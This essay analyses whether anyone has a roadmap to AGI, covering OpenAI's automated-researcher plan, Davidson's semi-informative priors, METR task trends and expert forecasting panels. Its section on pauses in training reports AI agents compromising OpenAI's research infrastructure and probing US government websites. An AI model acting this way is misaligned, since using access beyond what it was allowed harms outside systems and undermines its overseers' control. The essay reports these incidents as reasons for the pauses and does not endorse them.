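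Building an automated researcher has advantages over following a list of problems. A list can be wrong, as the lesson plan of Mikolov and colleagues was, and a laboratory that follows it may spend years on unnecessary work. An automated researcher would be useful whichever problem turned out to matter. For example, it could work on world models if LeCun is right that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world. It could also be copied. InfoCom describes a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and others in which full automation adds the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop frontier models.

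The plan has also produced some results that outsiders can debate. OpenAI set a goal a year ahead, published a definition and some data, and then reported lower numbers than a company interested only in publicity would have chosen. According to Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving a famous problem in 2026. He argues that much progress in both fields comes from applying known techniques very persistently, which machines are good at. If he is right, an automated researcher without much taste could still discover a lot by trying more things than people have time for.

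The plan to reach AGI by building an automated researcher may be circular. To find a missing step, a system has to recognise which questions are worth asking and tell a real result from an accident. These may be among the last abilities that AI acquires. If so, a machine that can do original research unaided is already close to AGI, and building one is hardly easier than building AGI itself. OpenAI's near-term answer is that people will provide the judgement while agents do the labour. This is plausible and already happening, but it means the pace of the plan depends on how quickly a few thousand people can have good ideas and check the results.

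Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recommend aiming for this partnership. They think self-improving AI is dangerous and may take time to achieve fully, so laboratories should instead train AI to work with researchers at every stage from ideas to experiments. OpenAI's description of working "in tandem" resembles their proposal, but Altman and Pachocki present it as an intermediate stage, while Weston and Foerster consider it the better goal.

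Even a fully automated AI researcher might not lead to AGI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) observes that laboratories which once set out to build general intelligence have narrowed their aim to coding and AI research, expecting the rest to follow. He doubts that it will follow quickly, because he thinks a system can't get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that supply comes only from slow, expensive work in the real world. An AI researcher in a data centre could invent a better training method, but it would still have nothing to train on for tasks such as running a hospital ward.

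Reed's argument is strongest for work that depends on other people and physical things, and weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. A defender of the laboratories could add that better algorithms might learn a new job from far fewer examples, much as a person does. That would require solving the problem of generalisation, which the plan relies on the automated researcher to do.

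A further objection concerns diminishing returns. Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. One simple way to picture this is to suppose that each unit of improvement leads to a further r units in the next round. The total is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If the loop is five times too weak, r is 0.2, and an initial gain of 1 eventually grows to 1.25. At r = 1, the gain grows without limit. Naam's own calculation is more elaborate and rests on assumptions that he admits could be wrong, but the simple version shows that his objection counts against an explosion, in which progress feeds on itself. The more modest hope that AI will help people find one or two missing ideas is unaffected, because it needs only some acceleration and some luck. Hinton, Pachocki and Clark's paper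 also lists diminishing returns, hardware limits and the difficulty of automating research completely as things that could prevent an explosion.

On balance, OpenAI has a real plan for the next stage of its research, with resources, dates and a direction that managers can use to decide what to fund. As a roadmap to AGI, it is incomplete in its final and most important stage, because nobody has specified what the automated researcher must discover or how anyone would know that it had discovered enough. The programmer Simon Willison joked on his blog that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's ["new AGI"]. The joke is partly right, since OpenAI previously had no route to its distant goal and is now pursuing a nearer one that is supposed to lead to a route.

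### Pauses in training

OpenAI's dates also depend on how often it has to pause work. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on the model to more secure environments. The computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week.

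Researchers used most of the spare capacity on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The restrictions therefore slowed work on the most capable models much more than they slowed research as a whole. OpenAI's September post, written after these events, still gave March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher. Another pause followed in late September, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models because agents had probed US government websites. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out on 18 November. So far the interruptions seem to have delayed work by weeks, which a plan with more than a year left can absorb.

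Longer delays are quite possible, and some would be deliberate. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. TheZvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that coordinated pacing or a pause would push the dates back. A missed deadline in 2028 could therefore mean either that the method had failed or that OpenAI had decided to wait.

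### Commercial motives and secrecy

OpenAI has tended to announce its plans as it takes steps toward raising money, when it has strong reason to sound sure of them. It gave the two dates on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital (Bellan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, 2025). The June 2026 plan appeared on the day the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, which doubts that this was a coincidence (*奥特曼押注2028*, 2026).

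OpenAI announced its plan before raising money, which is a reason to discount the confident tone. It doesn't show that the plan is false, because a company with an excellent plan would do the same. Some of what OpenAI has published is hard to explain as simple salesmanship. Its chief scientist has asked for the industry to slow down, and it has reported that agents fail at three quarters of some engineering tasks, which investors don't usually like to hear. A sceptic can reply that warnings about dangerous power also advertise that power, and outsiders can't easily rule out either reading.

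Secrecy is the more serious limit. OpenAI promises to be open about its progress towards self-improvement while protecting "proprietary information", and the details of a training method are what a competitor would want. It mostly publishes results, such as success rates and spending. Outsiders can use these to judge whether agents are improving, but not to learn which technical problems the company considers unsolved. Anthropic discloses less. Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence in its report, and Noahpinion remarks that readers have to guess how much of that report to believe.

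So one of these companies could have an unpublished roadmap to AGI, but the public evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Pachocki says his company lacks a theory of generalisation and is sometimes surprised by its largest experiments, and its researchers still describe finding the central ideas for each model as they go. A company that already knew all the steps would also have less need to build a machine to look for them. But this is an inference from a few statements by people who choose their words carefully, and it barely applies to Safe Superintelligence.

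Outsiders could learn more without any company giving away its methods. Hinton, Pachocki and Clark's paper proposes auditors inside the frontier laboratories and mandatory reports on a few indicators, including how much research is done by AI, how fast capability is rising and how far laboratories rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. OpenAI also supports mandatory reporting on progress towards self-improvement. OpenAI has described its automated researcher in three different ways, which would make it very difficult to check in March 2028 whether one existed. Definitions that every company had to use would make that check possible.

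## What the lack of a shared roadmap implies for timing and plausibility

Some company may have an unpublished roadmap to AGI, but the field doesn't share one. The lack of a shared roadmap is some evidence that AGI is far off, but hardly any evidence that it is impossible. People often go further and conclude that AGI must be far off, and a few conclude that it may be impossible.

### Why a missing plan is weak evidence of impossibility

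Whether a machine could have general intelligence depends on how brains and computers work, not on whether anyone has a roadmap for building one. In 1850 nobody had a workable plan for an aeroplane, but birds had already shown that something heavier than air could fly. Human brains are similar evidence that AGI is possible, because they are physical objects that have general intelligence.

A sceptic can still argue that AGI is impossible in practice, for example because no computer will ever match the brain. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, mentions a common estimate that the brain does about as much computation as one of the world's top three supercomputers. On a far more pessimistic estimate, which Bouchard hopes is wrong, matching a brain would take at least 300 times as much electricity as the United States uses. If the pessimistic estimate were right, it would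 be a serious reason to doubt that anyone could build AGI, even if researchers had a roadmap.

A long, unsuccessful search for a method can be a sign that none exists. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, before a proof in 1882 showed that it can't be done. But AI researchers have been searching for only about 70 years, and nobody has proved that AGI is impossible.

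The lack of a shared roadmap matters more for timing than for plausibility. Engineers who don't know the remaining steps must find them before they can start on them. The delay depends on how long those discoveries take, which people often don't consider when they infer from a missing plan that AGI is far off.

### From "no plan" to "not soon"

Written out in full, the inference has four steps:

1. Researchers have no complete account of how to build AGI.
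2. At least one necessary idea is therefore missing.
3. Finding a missing idea and turning it into a working system usually takes decades.
4. AGI is therefore probably decades away.

Bouchard argues that large language models won't become AGI and that some later approach will, but nobody knows what it is. Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard considers it "extremely unlikely" that it would go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, under a demanding definition that requires AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and be at least as reliable.

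A laboratory could already have every idea it needs to build AGI without being able to show that those ideas are enough, so the lack of a shared roadmap doesn't prove that ideas are missing. Scaling, for example, has little theory behind it, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits. A method this poorly understood could reach AGI or fall short of it, and in either case nobody would have had a full roadmap beforehand.

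Step 3 needs evidence about how long discoveries take. Bouchard writes that there is "no telling" how long the next approach will take to find. That is a reason for wide uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 0.1%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that a lot can happen in seven years. In 2018, there was little more than a paper or two on the approach behind today's language models. By 2025, such models could pass PhD qualifying exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

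Bouchard answered that those seven years had produced a lot of progress but no AGI. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that developers have tuned much of their software to current methods, so a new approach would hit bottlenecks of its own. The length of the interval also depends on which start and end dates are chosen. The standard procedure for training neural networks goes back to 1970, but AlexNet didn't make such networks the centre of the field until 2012. Examples that range from seven years to more than forty can't justify near-certainty that AGI won't come by 2032 or confidence that it will.

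### What insiders knew shortly before a breakthrough

Researchers who say that AGI is far off often mean that they can't see how to build it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that not seeing how to build something is a poor guide to when it will arrive, even for the people closest to the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first sustained chain reaction in uranium.

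Fermi's forecast was better than it sounds, since someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. He doubted that a chain reaction was possible at all, so his case is a reason for caution about claims of impossibility as well as predicted dates.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard the problem feels with their current tools, but the tools keep improving. Thinking "I don't see how to do the thing" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before. After asking around on Twitter, Yudkowsky guessed that in 2017 one computer science student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

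These cases suggest how much a missing plan should count. Yudkowsky notes that Fermi knew how to build his reactor by the last three months of the project. A missing plan rules out success only within the time it normally takes to go from having a plan to finishing the work. If that takes two years, a field without a plan is at least two years from success, and any longer wait remains possible. The gap could be longer for AGI if it needs new kinds of chips or years of data from the physical world, but no one knows that it does.

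When AGI arrives also depends on what the leading group knows, while a survey mostly records what typical researchers know. People outside Fermi's project could still have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away while his reactor was running. This is another reason for caution about surveys that probably include too few people from the frontier laboratories. One reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that the lack of visible signs is still weak evidence against a nearly finished AGI in some company's secret laboratory. That seems right, as long as the evidence is treated as only weak.

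Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI came from any worked-out model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested having a robot empty a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. The forecast held, but the panel's hesitation suggests that few of them had based "very far off" on a list of things AI would have to learn first.

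The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" alludes to a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who stayed calm reported it only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people respond to a fire alarm because it lets them act without looking foolish, and nothing will do the same for AGI. A shared roadmap could partly fill that role. If most of the field had agreed in advance that a certain result meant AGI was five years away, people would find it harder to dismiss that result when it came. Without such an agreement, they can dispute what every new result means.

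### Goals that stayed distant

Yudkowsky chose the examples of Wright and Fermi knowing how they had turned out, so they can't show how often people who see no way forward are in fact close to success. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and as of 2026 no power station sells electricity from it. For most of that time, anyone who said "I don't see how to make this work commercially, so it's probably decades away" was right.

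Fusion researchers have had detailed reactor designs and a large international project, ITER, with a construction schedule, but their goal stayed distant. Even a field with a shared plan can be far from success.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection. He writes that people who called flight decades away were sometimes correct, and that sixty years ago people were also predicting AGI in fifty years. He argues that the same words therefore carry little information either way. How little depends on how often technologies that experts can't see how to build get built soon anyway, and he doesn't give that number. If nine in ten were still unbuilt ten years later, "I don't see how" would be a good reason to put the chance of success within ten years at about 10%, in spite of Wright and Fermi. To estimate that number, a forecaster has to look at many research goals, including the ones that nobody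 reached.

### Davidson's forecast without a roadmap

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the winning roll. For AGI, nobody knows how many sides the die has. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report from Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, forecasts AGI when the odds are unknown in this way.

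He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived, so they have no roadmap and no way to judge how close the field is. AGI here means a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors"* explains, the model treats every calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let f be the chance that the person would have given to the very first year, and n the number of failed years since then. In the version Davidson prefers, the chance of success in the next year is:

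1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. After 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. For the next ten years, the chances of failure have to be multiplied:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 ≈ 97.4%

That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. In 1956 the same formula would have given 3.2%, so 70 years of failure have lowered the ten-year chance by less than a fifth. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to be surprised by 70 years without it. The long history of failure is therefore weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than it sounds, and a very low forecast has to come mostly from a low starting value.

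Nobody can measure that starting value directly. Laplace's simple rule would set f at 1/2, but that implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research, which is absurd. Davidson instead looked at comparable goals. For 11 ambitious scientific and technical achievements, the median time to completion was 75 years, though he had to correct for the list containing only successes. A set of notable mathematical conjectures, not chosen for difficulty, gave a chance of about 1/170 a year. The conjectures are better data, but proving one isn't much like building AGI. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in the next ten years would be 0.9% at the low end of that range and 5.6% at the high end.

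### Counting effort instead of years

The result changes if a trial is a certain amount of research instead of a year. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done. Davidson assumed that AI research grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The numbers of past failures and coming trials both increase by that factor. With f still at 1/300 for an ordinary year, the ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

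In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest training run so far. The number of trials then grows very quickly, because chips get cheaper while companies spend more on them. Davidson's estimates, made with data up to the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
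| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave half the weight in the 15% estimate to versions that start counting failures only once researchers had enough computing power for a system comparable to a brain. On this view, failures in the 1970s were to be expected and provide almost no evidence about timing.

Combining the three versions, and allowing an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His estimate fell to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, which is the more relevant figure now for anyone who thinks AGI doesn't exist yet.

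### What knowing the steps would change

Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, such as ten breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as before. AGI was then much less likely in the early decades, but after about 50 years the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's. The later estimates are close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and there may be only one.

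A good roadmap would show forecasters how many independent and difficult steps remain. They would have to lower their estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence if there were several, and could raise it if there were only one. Without such a roadmap, they have no reason to go far above or below the rate at which comparable goals have been achieved.

The model also gives a rough measure of how much past failure should count towards AGI being impossible. Suppose a person started with a 20% chance that it is, and otherwise used f = 1/300. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failed years is about 82%, and if it is impossible, the chance is 100%. The updated chance that AGI is impossible is then:

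0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82) ≈ 23%

So 64 years without success would raise it by only about three percentage points. Even with the more optimistic f of 1/100, it would rise only to 29%.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the model useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" to which a probability could be assigned. Davidson had anticipated this objection, arguing that his results don't depend much on taking the trials literally, since his inputs largely determine them. That answers the objection, but he chose those inputs partly by intuition. A bigger limitation is that the model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. A forecaster in 2026 knows far more than someone who has been in isolation since 1956, so 2.6% or 4.6% is a starting point before considering that evidence.

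### Two routes to a date

A forecaster can bring in some of that evidence by separating two ways AGI might arrive. Either current methods are enough, with more computing power and ordinary improvements, or researchers need at least one new idea. Let p be the chance that current methods are enough. The chance of AGI by some date is then:

P = p × (chance by that date if current methods suffice) + (1 − p) × (chance if they do not)

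All the figures in this table are illustrative, for AGI by 2036:

| Chance that current methods suffice (p) | Chance by 2036 if they do | Chance by 2036 if they don't | Total (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 39% |

In the top row, a forecaster who is 70% sure that current methods will fall short still gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving within about ten years. That forecaster would probably have answered "unlikely" in the 2025 AAAI survey, where 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Anyone who concludes that AGI won't arrive by 2036 just because current methods won't be enough is putting zero in the third column.

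The third column should matter most to sceptics about current methods. With p at 30%, adding 20 percentage points to the second column raises the total by 6 points, while adding 20 to the third raises it by 14. The lack of a roadmap also matters most there, because the third column depends on how fast people can find ideas they don't yet have. If AI systems become good at helping to look for those ideas, as OpenAI hopes, even someone with a very low p should expect AGI sooner.

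### Why a survey share can't stand in for p

Bouchard cites a survey in which about three quarters of experts doubted scaling, and treats this as a reason to doubt near-term AGI. The survey measured how many experts hold this view, so the remaining quarter can't be used as an estimate of p, the probability that scaling will succeed. If every respondent had given scaling a 30% chance, all of them would have ticked "unlikely", and the share of optimists would have been zero.

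The AAAI result is compatible with quite different average probabilities. If the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance on average and the others gave it 70%, the average for the whole group would be 32%. If the two groups gave it 5% and 60% instead, the average would be 18%. AAAI didn't ask respondents for probabilities, and its question was about scaling alone, which is narrower than p.

Another mistake is to multiply too many probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 60% chance that researchers will find the necessary algorithms in time, and multiplies it by nine other factors. The product of ten factors can easily fall below 1% even when each is more likely than not. If each had a 60% chance, the product would be about 0.6%.

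A commenter asked exactly what the 60% referred to, because the later factors also included the possibility that the algorithms wouldn't work in a realistic amount of time. Multiplying the factors is correct only if each is the chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The method also needs a complete list of what AGI requires, which is a large part of what a roadmap would contain. The product is too low if AGI can arrive without one of the items, or if success with one makes the others much easier.

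### Trends that need no list of steps

Many forecasters who expect AGI soon extrapolate from trends, so they don't have to say which discoveries will lead to it. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that growth in computing power and in the number of skilled people working on algorithms has driven progress, and that this growth looks set to continue until at least 2028. By extending recent results, it projects systems that beat people at coding and scientific reasoning and can finish months-long projects on their own.

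The most popular trend is METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives two recent values for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. From there, the dates depend on how long each doubling takes:

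| Doubling time | 8-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks (about a month of work) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, close to recent estimates | October 2026 | April 2028 |
| 7 months, close to METR's figure for 2019–2025 | February 2027 | September 2029 |

The two dates for month-long tasks are less than a year and a half apart, which makes the method look more precise than it is. METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models properly, so it is hard to tell from them whether the trend still holds. They are also all software tasks, and a system that can do a month of programming might be unable to do many other jobs.

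Forecasters had even less of a trend to extend on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a system in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5% at the release in March 2026, 30% in July, and 62.7% in September, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Someone extrapolating from the March results would have predicted almost no progress. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. If the test measures only some of the abilities that make people general, a high score also means less than it would have in March, and test designers can usually find out which abilities they missed only after a model has passed.

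Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which has moved more smoothly. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024. A forecaster can therefore make a reasonable guess at next year's score. But the index doesn't define a score for AGI, so predicting a date for AGI also requires a separate argument about which score would be enough.

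Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, also uses company revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and he expects AGI to arrive at revenues well below that. If Anthropic's growth continued at its current rate, its revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years, which he doesn't expect to happen. At OpenAI's slower rate, about a tripling each year, revenue would reach the level he associates with AGI by the early 2030s. Revenue is hard to fake and covers many kinds of work, but a company could earn trillions from tools that still need people to work with them.

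Extrapolating any of these trends assumes that researchers will keep finding new ideas at about the same rate, because part of past progress came from ideas such as training models to reason at length. 80,000 Hours says almost as much when it notes that new drivers of progress have come along every couple of years. The assumption is reasonable for the next year or two, given the field's good recent record, but much less secure for a forecast that depends on several more such discoveries, or on spending that can't keep multiplying after 2028.

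### A panel that says 2050 and a think tank that says 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters" with strong prediction records. In April and May 2026 it asked how likely most panelists were to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

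The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. So most of the panel considers AGI possible this century, though many expect a long wait.

Kokotajlo's dates are much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its next update. In the July interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research and development.

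Part of the gap of more than 20 years comes from the difference in milestones. A company could automate its programming long before any system outperformed nearly all lawyers, managers and accountants at a reasonable price. Under the institute's question, AGI also doesn't count as having arrived until most panelists agree that it exists, and if Yudkowsky is right about how people react to ambiguous signs, that agreement could come years after the technology. Forecasts of other people's future opinions are also easy to misread. After readers pointed out such a mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its presentation of the answers to one question.

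The panel also gives a later date for a milestone that the two groups define in nearly the same way. Its median expert expected AI to complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. At a doubling time of four to seven months, METR's trend reaches that point between October 2026 and February 2027. The experts expected the record at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. Many panelists therefore seem to expect trends to slow, including on tasks where models were improving quickly. They may have good reasons, but a belief that AGI needs a missing idea doesn't easily explain why AI would need four years to complete somewhat longer programming tasks.

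Kokotajlo thinks several paradigm shifts may lie between today's systems and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His early dates depend on researchers making such shifts quickly. He says that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning would soon stall, and that researchers overcame each proposed barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do, but that this matters less for AI research, where a laboratory can generate huge amounts of data.

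That record is a good reason not to trust any single claim about a barrier. It is weaker evidence about the future, because researchers presumably got past the easier barriers first, and people tend to stop mentioning a barrier once it is gone. His argument about data also covers only AI research, while the panel's definition covers every office job.

Kokotajlo and a typical panelist could agree that current methods have a 30% chance of being enough for AGI and still disagree widely about the date. Suppose both gave AGI an 80% chance by 2036 if current methods suffice. If they don't suffice, Kokotajlo might give researchers a 70% chance of finding the missing ideas in time, and the panelist 10%. Their overall chances of AGI by 2036 would then be 73% and 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement could be mostly about how quickly researchers will find any missing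 ideas, even if both agree on how likely it is that any are missing.

It is unclear how much of the real gap this explains. The institute asked its panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but left the answers out of its published highlights. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Despite this variation, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

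Both forecasts could be right. AI companies could automate their own programming in 2028 and then spend two decades getting machines to do everyone else's office work, if those jobs need data that a laboratory can't generate. The panel would be wrong by decades only if the automated programmers also found a quick way for machines to learn those other jobs.
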